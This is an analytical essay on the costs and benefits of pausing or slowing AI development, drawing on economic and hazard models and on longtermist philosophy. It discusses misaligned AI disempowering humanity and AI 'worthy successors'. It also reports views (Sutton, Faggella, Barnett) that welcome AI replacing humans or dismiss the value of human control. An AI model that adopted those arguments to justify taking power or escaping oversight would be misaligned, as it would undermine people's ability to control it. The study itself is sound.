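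Another worry is that a society that stops growing will not remain stable. Ord thinks it plausible that the world is more stable when its economy grows steadily at 3–5% a year. He notes that extra growth would then be good for an economy growing at 2% and possibly bad for one already growing at 5%. AI companies that want to slow from extremely fast progress to somewhat fast progress are far from the 2% case.

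Ord also accepts that progress may be better than stasis, even if it eventually leads to humanity's end. On the invented curve, a society that stayed at today's level for the full million years would produce 1 million units instead of 100 million. It might not last that long, because stagnation is not safe once any risky technology exists, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in a later version of their paper. They find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a stagnant society could expect to produce only about 1,000 units. This is a strong argument against stopping for ever, but a much weaker one against a temporary pause, unless the pause makes permanent stagnation more likely.

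*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, an online reply to Ord, argues that we should act as if the end date is fixed, because the most is at stake in futures where it is. A civilisation that destroys itself has a shorter history, and has probably governed itself badly and failed to spread through space. If the two kinds of future are equally likely, most of the value lies in the futures with a fixed end date, where faster progress helps. The reply grants that the advice would change if self-destruction were, say, 15 times as likely and the other futures only 10 times as valuable.

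That concession is too generous. On Ord's formulas, the gain or loss from arriving a year sooner does not depend on the total value of either future. Arriving sooner adds a year at the final level if the end date is fixed, and it removes a year at today's level whether or not the date is fixed. Even with odds of 15 to 1 in favour of self-destruction, arriving sooner is still better on balance if the final years are more than 16 times as good as the present ones. The reply's other admission, that moving faster may itself make self-destruction more likely, does more damage to its case. Any such increase in risk lowers the expected value of the entire future, and that loss easily outweighs the benefit of arriving a year earlier.

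All of this assumes that life today is good on balance. Ord notes that if the present had negative value, skipping a year of it would be an improvement even though the end would come sooner. The online reply mentions factory farming as a reason technology's past effects might look terrible to someone who counts animal suffering. Such a person could oppose a pause because it would prolong a bad period, provided that AI would end it.

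### Changing speed or changing direction

So far, a delay has meant that everything in civilisation happens later. Real AI policy slows one technology while medicine, politics and safety research carry on, so it changes both when superintelligence arrives and what the world is like when it does. Beckstead's philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), drew this distinction between speeding up development, which takes the world along the same path more quickly, and a trajectory change, which puts it on a different path.

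He illustrates the difference with Thomas Edison and the United States Constitution. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so his main long-run effect was to make the world develop a little faster. The Constitution was written by a particular group of men who could easily have written a different document, and it became hard to alter once it was in place. Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change, but there are smaller ones, such as a lasting shift in social norms that might make the future a thousandth or a millionth better.

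Beckstead argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speeding up progress. If humanity can expect to last ten billion years, cutting that risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years. People today could probably speed up progress by decades at most.

But Beckstead also shows that speed can matter through its effect on risk. Suppose that major nuclear powers have a 1% chance of going to war with each other over the next hundred years, that such a war has a 1% chance of becoming a major nuclear war, and that a major nuclear war has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Getting through the same development in 99 years would avoid a hundredth of that danger. This cuts the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, which is worth 100 expected years if the future could last ten billion. The indirect benefit of a one-year advance is then about 100 times the direct one.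 He calls the calculation speculative and accepts that someone else might produce one in which speed adds to the danger, but he thinks it unlikely that all the effects cancel out.

Applied to AI, his numbers mean that a year's delay loses 100 expected years through longer exposure to nuclear war. The delay makes up for this if it reduces the risk from launching AI by one in 100 million. His guess about the risk of nuclear extinction is very low, and a higher one would increase the loss in proportion. In either case, the comparison is between the delay's effects on the two risks, since the lost year itself hardly matters.

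A pause could change the direction of development without preventing any catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought, argues that values, institutions and the division of resources might become fixed this century and shape civilisation indefinitely. Extra time might let more people take part in decisions about these, or it might let a government entrench itself, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. A lasting loss of 1% from entrenchment would outweigh the safety gain from many short pauses.

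If faster progress across the board turned out to be harmful, Ord would prefer to advance some kinds of progress ahead of others. He suggests that moral and institutional progress might be worth speeding up and that technological progress might even need to slow down. This is close to what supporters of pacing want for AI. But as the online reply to Ord points out, advances in one field affect others in ways nobody predicts. A rule that slowed safety research as much as it slowed AI itself would cause delay without improving safety.

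### If later benefits count for less

Ord gives a year of happiness the same weight whenever it happens. Economists often apply a pure time discount rate, which makes a benefit count for less just because it comes later. This differs from discounting money, which makes sense if future people will be richer and so gain less from each extra dollar.

A pure discount rate of 1% a year reverses the ranking in the example. A unit of value a thousand years from now counts for less than one 20,000th of a unit today. The ten-year delay reduces the discounted total by about 8.6%, and the century of slightly slower growth reduces it by about 0.6%. The lower ceiling reduces it by about one part in 200,000, because it makes no difference for nearly a thousand years. Humanity's end is a million years away and has practically no weight, so it no longer matters whether progress changes its date.

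Discounting also raises the safety gain needed to justify a pause. Without discounting, the ten-year pause had to raise the chance of a good outcome by eight in a million. At 1% a year, it has to raise that chance from 80% to almost 88%. The five-year constraint that passed the earlier test with a score of 1.036 would score about 0.99 on this curve and fail. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is and how much a pause would reduce that danger can therefore disagree about the pause because one of them discounts the future by 1% a year.

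In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, an online discussion among advocates of progress, one reader's first reaction was that Ord seemed to assume a zero discount rate. Ord does assume this, and he defends it. Experiments suggest that people care little about when a benefit arrives if it goes to somebody else, and most moral philosophers think that people matter equally whenever they live. Ord argues that if faster progress is good only because society is impatient, the case for it amounts to taking from future people to benefit present ones. The same objection applies to anyone who opposes a pause solely because of a pure discount rate.

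Another participant in that discussion suggested a discount rate slightly above zero, because nobody knows how long humanity will survive. This is a better reason, but it concerns risk rather than impatience. A steady extinction risk of 0.1% a year reduces the expected value of later years just as a 0.1% discount rate does. Ord prefers to model the risk explicitly, so that it can vary over time and respond to what people do. A fixed rate would leave out the effect that matters most for AI, because the purpose of slowing down is to reduce that risk.

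## Whether more intelligence means more value

In the thousand-year example, a ceiling 1% lower meant 1% less value in every later year. Real safety rules limit value only indirectly, by limiting what AI can do or who decides what it does, so the loss depends on how closely value follows intelligence. Some writers think the two rise together, so that holding back AI holds back nearly everything worth having. Others think a galaxy full of superintelligent machines could be worth nothing, in which case no value would be lost by limiting them.

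### The case for letting intelligence grow

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. Beff Jezos (the pen name of the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord base this goal on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue that matter tends to become more common when it is good at capturing energy and using it to maintain and copy itself. Life arose this way, and intelligence helps living things find more energy. Markets do something similar for societies by steering resources towards the companies and states that use them best. They conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and e/acc wants people to help the process along. The movement values the growth of civilisation and intelligence, whether or not the minds involved are biological.

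*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* bases its objection to regulation on evolutionary biology. According to a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher, natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more within it. By this reasoning, a regulator who forbids some ways of building AI reduces variety, so civilisation adapts more slowly. *Notes* adds that no central authority could understand a system as complex as civilisation well enough to make up for the lost experiments. If this is right, a brief pause would lose some growth, while a permanent limit would leave society unable to adapt at all.

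Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), reaches a similar position with a different argument. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He reasons that nobody has the authority to run the whole world according to one plan, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

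Sutton welcomes this outcome as well as predicting it. He sees designed beings as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Parents create intelligent children without understanding intelligence, but designers who understood it could keep improving it. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) opposes centralised control based on fear or safety and prefers decentralised cooperation. He thinks a strict safety regime would leave power with humans, whose record he considers poor.

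The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is more selective about what should replace us. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he interviews Sutton for a series about the "worthy successor", an AI so capable and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. Faggella wants such an AI to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and experiences, because he thinks most possible value lies beyond anything a human mind can reach. On this view, a rule that kept AI as a tool forever would forfeit that value. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on the idea at which Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued for such a rule.

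Faggella's standard is also a reason for caution. If an AI took over before anyone knew whether it was conscious, it might turn out to be an unworthy successor, and by then nobody could replace it.

### Why intelligence might not bring value

E/acc supporters infer what people should want from what the universe tends to do. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an online discussion, one participant calls this the naturalistic fallacy and complains that supporters respond by saying it is pointless to fight the universe. That response doesn't show that the outcome would be good. It also weakens the case against regulation, because if physics guarantees ever greater civilisations, a ten-year pause can do them little harm.

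Fisher's theorem has a similar problem, since fitness in biology means success at reproducing, which is not directly connected to welfare. Chickens have been very successful at reproducing since people began to farm them. Yet Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, counts tens of billions of farmed animals a year with miserable lives.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he sets out in *Superintelligence*, is the best-known reason to separate intelligence from value. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Greater intelligence would help it turn more galaxies into paperclips, but wouldn't give it a reason to stop. The thesis implies that nobody can infer good goals from intelligence alone, but it doesn't show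 how likely such an AI is, only that one is possible.

A very intelligent being might still discover what is morally right, but Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes an immortal dictator who learns what is good and doesn't care, or who deliberately avoids hearing the arguments. Patel put a simpler version of this objection to Sutton, saying that Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. A seizure of power by an AI would not be voluntary, so even Sutton has some reason to support work that prevents it.

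An advanced civilisation may also have no one conscious to enjoy it. Bostrom imagines such a society, full of economic and technological marvels, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. The e/acc notes deny that this is a danger. They propose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, and that "zombie" intelligences, which feel nothing, would lose out to conscious ones.

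*Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, an online critique, rightly treats this claim as a crux. If it's wrong, the fastest-growing civilisation could contain nothing of value. The notes offer no evidence that consciousness gives a competitor any advantage. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that nothing in today's AIs resembles them. It also argues that an AI with almost any goal would probably study physics, because physics is useful, but might not pursue everything else that people value. Even if conscious minds win the competition, it may reward those that work hardest, whether or not they enjoy their lives.

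### What a future run by misaligned AI might be worth

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. If so, the loss would be the difference in quality between that civilisation and ours.

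The same essay also considers human extinction from other causes. If most other mammals survived, it gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation, and if none did, about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these replacements were as good as we would have been, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than people usually assume. A nuclear war or pandemic during a delay in AI development would then be a smaller loss to the long-run future.

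In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett is optimistic about how good an AI civilisation would be. He argues that if consciousness is a purely physical process, we should expect advanced AIs to be conscious, and that they will probably share many of our moral concepts because they learn from human data. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, also by Barnett, suggests that people dismiss such futures largely because they picture AIs making paperclips. He tentatively concludes that alignment work might have roughly no value to someone who judges outcomes by total welfare.

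Barnett is responding partly to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has asked which AIs would make good successors. Christiano thinks people who trust AI to flourish in its own way are comparing it to their children, when a corporation would be just as good a comparison. An automated PepsiCo that spread across the galaxy in pursuit of something like profit might or might not create anything of value. He also treats whether an AI deserves kindness and whether it wants good things as separate questions. We might owe an AI decent treatment and still have good reason not to let it control the galaxies. Forced to guess, he said that an unaligned AI's own flourishing would recover about 25% of the value lost by building it, but that further thought could change his estimate to zero or to more than 90%.

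If a good future is worth 1 and one run by misaligned AI is worth 0.3, getting the good future instead gains 0.7. A safety rule that cuts the chance of the bad future by five percentage points is therefore worth 3.5% of the value of a good future. It would be worth 5% if the bad future had no value.

This also changes the earlier test. If v is the value of a future run by misaligned AI relative to a good one, D/p in the first bracket becomes D(1 − v) / (p + (1 − p)v). The table uses the other numbers from the original example and treats every bad outcome as a future run by misaligned AI.

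| Value of the misaligned future (v) | What a five-point cut is worth | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.5 points | 1.080 |
| 0 | 5 points | 1.036 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 points | 1.018 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 points | 1.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 points | 0.980 |

The constraint passes as long as v is below about 0.54. Christiano's guess is well under that, but his range extends far above it. When v is 0.3, a 3.4% chance of the constraint becoming permanent is enough to cancel its benefit, instead of about 5%.

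The first row also matters. A misaligned AI that created large-scale suffering would make the future worse than an empty one, and preventing that outcome would be worth more than five points. Anyone who allows that v might be 0.9 has no strong reason to rule this out.

On the person-affecting view, most of this is irrelevant, because if the AI kills everyone, the civilisation it builds does not benefit the people it killed, however happy its inhabitants are.

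### Survival may secure only a small part of what is possible

So far, any future in which humanity survives and keeps control has counted as 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most futures in which we survive would fall far short of the best we could achieve. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and they use gambles to define the values in between. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

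In one illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average future in which it survives is worth 0.1, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 1. The expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this by 0.02, but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 0.72, or 36 times as much.

They expect large losses because a single moral mistake could ruin a future that seems wonderful to the people living in it. Such a society might, for example, treat vast numbers of conscious digital minds as property or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. To model this, they suppose that a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03, compared with 0.48 for the best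 feasible future.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an online critique, objects that the model leaves out futures of negative value, which may not be hard to produce. The number of factors is also a guess, and it largely determines the result. A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit, either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Superintelligence could similarly help people find the best future, if somebody with power wanted to reach it.

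These low averages don't by themselves weaken the case for a pause. If surviving futures are worth 0.1 on average with or without the pause, that figure cancels out of the test. But if a pause raised the average from 0.1 to 0.11, the total would increase by 10%, more than the 6.25% gained by raising the chance of survival from 80% to 85%. If it lowered the average to 0.09, the loss would outweigh the safety gain. Who governs during a pause, and what they do with the time, could therefore matter more than the reduction in risk.

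Misaligned AI also looks less bad by comparison if humans achieve little of what is possible on average. If they achieve a tenth of it, an AI civilisation that achieves 3% would be worth 30% as much as ours.

### If value levels off

Much depends on whether doubling a civilisation's resources can double the value it creates. On a linear view, it can. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. On a bounded view, value approaches a limit as resources grow, and a modest civilisation might already be close to it.

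Forethought compares these views using a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives, mostly without suffering or war. The figures below are illustrative.

| How value grows | Common-sense utopia | Best future | Worst future | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bounded above only | 0.8 | 1 | −10,000 | 0 |

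In one hypothetical choice, a permanent limit on AI guarantees the common-sense utopia, while building superintelligence offers an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. On the linear view, the limit would be a disaster because the gamble is worth 8,000 times as much. If value is bounded above and below, the two options are equally good. They are also equally good if value is bounded only above, but in that case adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst outcome lowers the gamble's value from 0.8 to −0.2, which makes the limit far better.

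Someone unsure which view is right might average the three rows. The utopia then scores 0.533 and the gamble 0.8, so the gamble wins. But a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst future lowers the gamble's score to about 0.47, and the limit wins. Forethought warns against relying on such averages because different ways of putting the views on a common scale give different answers. Under the methods it finds most plausible, the linear view has more influence than in a simple average.

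The paper also gives reasons to doubt that bounded views make a great future easy to reach. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small a part of the total that value is practically linear over the range we can affect. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, much depends on how good and bad things are combined. If each has its own limit, a civilisation spanning around 10²² stars could lose more than half of its achievable value because one star's worth of resources went to something terrible. Views that add up good and bad first and then limit the balance avoid this problem, but they imply that a tiny change in the balance can turn a future as bad as extinction into a nearly perfect one.

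Intelligence might also matter a great deal because the best uses of resources could be vastly better than ordinary ones, and perhaps only a superintelligence could discover them. *Against Maxipok* cites a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But it also cites research in which perceived intensity rises only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and it doubts that the best uses are so extreme. These findings come from human experience, so they are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built.

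### Constraints that could lower the ceiling

A permanent limit on AI capability might prevent anyone from ever reaching the best future, while a waiting period or a speed limit does not. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for closing "the gates" to superintelligence and to AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and for building other kinds of AI instead.

Political arrangements can lower the ceiling on the future's value even if technology continues to advance. In an example from *Against Maxipok*, a world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioweapons from 1% to zero, but would lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. This would be a bad trade because expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.95. If the same government cut the risk from 20% to 10%, expected value would rise from 0.8 to 0.855, and the trade would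 be good. The five-year constraint in the original example would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the ceiling by less than about 3.5%.

Permanent human control is harder to assess because it sounds safe. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics no human can follow. People can approve the design without understanding it, or refuse and lose whatever it would have achieved. If they always refuse, civilisation can do only what humans understand.

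Control may also be unjust to the AIs. Saad (2025) argues that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to treat them well without letting them threaten humanity. A civilisation made up mostly of digital minds that humans own could waste most of its potential, even if its human citizens are delighted with it. Giving digital minds full rights carries a different risk. They could multiply until they outvoted everyone else, which would be a terrible loss if human values are distinctively important.

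Humans in control might also stop changing their minds. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI in several places and check its successors against the original. Until now, death has helped to remove old values by removing the people who held them. If leaders lived indefinitely, or if each generation could choose the values of the next, today's moral errors could last as long as civilisation does.

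### Reasons to accept a lower ceiling

Some people would accept these losses. An essay in Berfrois argues that longtermists, who give priority to the distant future, should care as much about keeping humanity human as about avoiding extinction. Its author thinks that humanity is valuable in itself and that we cannot make moral judgements about inhuman futures. The second claim could justify hesitating before an irreversible choice among such futures, but if we can't judge them, we also can't know that they are worse.

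Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend a position between this and Sutton's. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. But they also hold that an AI successor able to carry on that value might be useful if extinction became a serious threat. Their argument would not support replacing humans in the absence of such a threat.

A world with a permanent limit on AI could also be very good, even if the limit lowered how good it could become. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse writes that a future with one 100,000th of the best achievable value need not be barren or hollow. He thinks that views on which humanity should continue for ever are less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed". Someone who would be content with the common-sense utopia and thinks superintelligence is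 likely to kill everyone has a coherent reason to prefer a permanent limit.

Many supporters of caution don't have to go that far. Christiano prefers aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, because people who stay in control can think for longer and hand over power later if they choose. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) also lists slowing the rise of superintelligence and making "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. If strict human control halved the value of the next thousand years and then ended, it would reduce the value of a million-year future by at most about 0.05%, compared with 50% if it never ended.

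## Economic and hazard models that weigh growth against extinction

A temporary restriction has to end at some point, and ending it too late can be as bad a mistake as ending it too early. Damon Binder's timing model of 2021 looks for the best moment by asking how likely humanity is to survive both the wait and the launch. If superintelligence launches after t years, the chance of success is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p₀ × e^(−rt))

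where b is the yearly background risk, p₀ is the launch risk today and r is the rate of safety progress. (In the earlier test, p was the chance of a good outcome, so a p of 80% there corresponds to a p₀ of 20% here.) The chance of surviving until the launch, e^(−bt), shrinks with every year of waiting, while the chance that the launch goes well grows.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose the launch risk has fallen to p. Another year of waiting lowers it by about r × p. But there is also a chance b that something else destroys humanity during that year, which matters only if the launch would have gone well, so the loss is b × (1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile until the gain and the loss are equal:

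r × p = b × (1 − p), which gives p = b / (b + r)

The value of a good future multiplies both the benefit and the cost of delay, so it cancels out, and the best time to proceed is the same whether civilisation would last a thousand years or a billion.

Suppose launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year (an r of about 0.105), while background risk is 0.1% a year. The chance of success is highest after a wait of about 29 years, when launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%. The chance of success is then 96%, compared with 80% for launching immediately. If background risk is instead 1% a year, the best wait is 8 years.

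| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 51 years | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 7 years | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 79 years | 9.0% | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | none | 20% | 80% |

If safety progress is very fast, the wait is short because the work is soon done. If progress is slow, the wait can last most of a century, but if it is slower still, waiting is not worthwhile. With a background risk of 0.1%, this is the case when launch risk falls by less than about 0.4% a year.

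Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. In the 29-year example, the first ten years raise the chance of success from 80% to 92%, and the last nine add less than one percentage point. A government that stopped waiting after ten years would still get about three quarters of the benefit of waiting all 29.

Governments may also disagree about b. One that expects a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a war would launch at a risk of 8.7%, although humanity as a whole would do better if it waited until the risk fell to 0.9%. Binder warns that publishing safety techniques could therefore backfire by making a launch just safe enough to tempt such a government. But this is a problem only if somebody more cautious would otherwise have launched first, because if nobody did, the same government would launch anyway once the risk fell to 8.7%.

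### Safety work needs more than time

Binder's formula assumes that launch risk falls over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes safety depend on computing power instead. An AI company divides its growing supply between serving customers, capability research and safety research. A powerful model adds risk every month it is in use, and each advance to a stronger model adds more. Slowing down without doing more safety research therefore increases the total risk, because the company makes the same advances but keeps each model in use for longer.

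Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control along the way. Gan then supposes that a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk near 1% and to delay progress by no more than a year. Without protection, the final model's risk would be 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

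The company can keep both promises by doing safety research first and then following its original development path. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

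That is a very good trade if the assumptions are right. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan finds that no policy can keep both promises if its productivity is less than 57% of what the scenario assumes.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Binder counts only survival, while the economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asks how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. In his model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. Jones says he made up the risk figure. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant.

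The planner should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth 10 times annual consumption, 10 being the ratio of growth to risk in this case. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each extra dollar, so the value of life rises relative to consumption until running the AI is no longer worth the risk.

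How soon the planner stops the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer if they survive. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, the planner never starts in either case, because the ratio of growth to risk is only 5 and a year of life is already worth 6 times annual consumption.

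With γ at 2, a year at today's American standard of living is worth 6 units and a year of infinite consumption is worth only 7, so even infinite consumption would justify only a limited risk of extinction. If the alternative were to stay at today's level forever, the planner would accept up to a one in seven chance of extinction. But growth of 2% a year would deliver about half of the gain anyway, after discounting, so the limit falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

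That figure comes from a second model, in which the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and all the extinction risk comes at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
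| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives matter much more than extra wealth when γ is 2 or 3. Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are in the same units, so a reduction in one can directly offset an increase in the other, whereas extra wealth has diminishing returns. His example cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

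Giving future generations more weight makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer and the population would grow faster. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a planner who maximises total wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 50%.

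Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would reject this, and he admits that those who consider extinction worse would accept less risk. In his model, richer people would also accept less risk. With γ at 2, someone with half of average American consumption would start using the AI at a yearly risk of up to 4%, while someone with twice the average would refuse above 0.8%.

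### Now, later or never

The large numbers in Jones's table come from comparing adopting AI now with never having it. They are not arguments against a pause, which would postpone the longer lives and higher consumption rather than forgo them. Jones says that it may be best to wait while safety improves, and that his calculations apply once no further improvement is possible.

The difference is large. Suppose launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, as in the 29-year example, while the economy grows by 2% a year. The waits below follow from adding this falling risk to Jones's second model, though he did not calculate them himself. They assume no background risk of extinction beyond what his discount rate may already include.

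| What AI brings | γ | Risk accepted if the choice is now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | about 1 | 35% | 12 years | 5.8% |
| 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | 30 years | 0.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 2 | 7.1% | 25 years | 1.4% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 2 | 30% | 13 years | 5.3% |

A planner who would accept a 30% risk if there were only one chance to launch should still wait 13 years rather than launch at a 20% risk. This result depends on safety improving steadily. If safety stopped improving after two years, with launch risk at 16%, that planner should launch immediately.

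Tom Houlden (2024), in an online extension of *The AI Dilemma*, adds growth without AI and the option of a pause to Jones's first model. If the economy can grow by 2% a year without AI, a planner with γ close to 1 should run the AI for 15 years instead of 37. Houlden then considers a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If the pause cuts that yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth, it is worthwhile only when γ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by a tenth. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by up to about 0.4% in the cases where it is not worthwhile.

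Houlden also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, and finds pauses of 5 and 13 years in cases where the yearly risk falls by about 10% with each year of waiting. In his original results, planners with a higher γ never paused. In August 2025 he reported that his code had settled on local solutions instead of the best ones, and that the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses the original missed. The exact lengths therefore deserve little weight, but the correction strengthens the case for pausing.

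### Buying safety with money

A society could also pay for safety directly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American government agencies assign to saving a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

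In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years, and spending could eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even without counting future generations. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, the best level of spending still averages more than 8% of output, though spending nothing is best if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

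The paper assumes that AI will arrive anyway and doesn't consider delaying it. But money that speeds up safety research would also shorten the best delay. In the illustration of Binder's model, doubling the yearly fall in launch risk from 10% to 20% would cut the wait from 29 years to 17. If money can't speed up the research, perhaps because researchers have to study each new model before they know what is wrong with it, spending may not be able to replace delay.

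### Growing out of danger

Binder assumes that background risk stays the same while the world waits, but it might rise or fall as society develops. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it, and that those that survive become much safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this. As in Jones's models, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so they are willing to give up more for safety. In the model, yearly extinction risk is proportional to

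A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The numbers α and β measure how strongly risk responds to each. At first, people consume everything they can and risk rises with technology. Later they sacrifice more and more for safety, and risk falls towards zero. Economists call such a hump a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern for pollution.

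Long-run survival requires β to be larger than α and γ to be above 1. The first condition means that a society would become safer if it stopped raising its consumption and spent all further growth on safety. If γ is not above 1, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that risk never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

If both conditions hold, faster growth shortens the dangerous period. Expecting a richer future also gives people a reason to spend more on safety today. In one simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall around 2050, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

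That gain is small. In the simulation, ten years without technological progress, at today's risk of 0.1% a year, would lower the chance of survival by only about 0.6 percentage points, although Aschenbrenner warned in his original 2019 draft that even short-term stagnation could "substantially curtail the future of humanity". If superintelligence had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, cutting that risk by one percentage point would more than offset the loss from the ten-year pause.

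### Why AI may not fit the model

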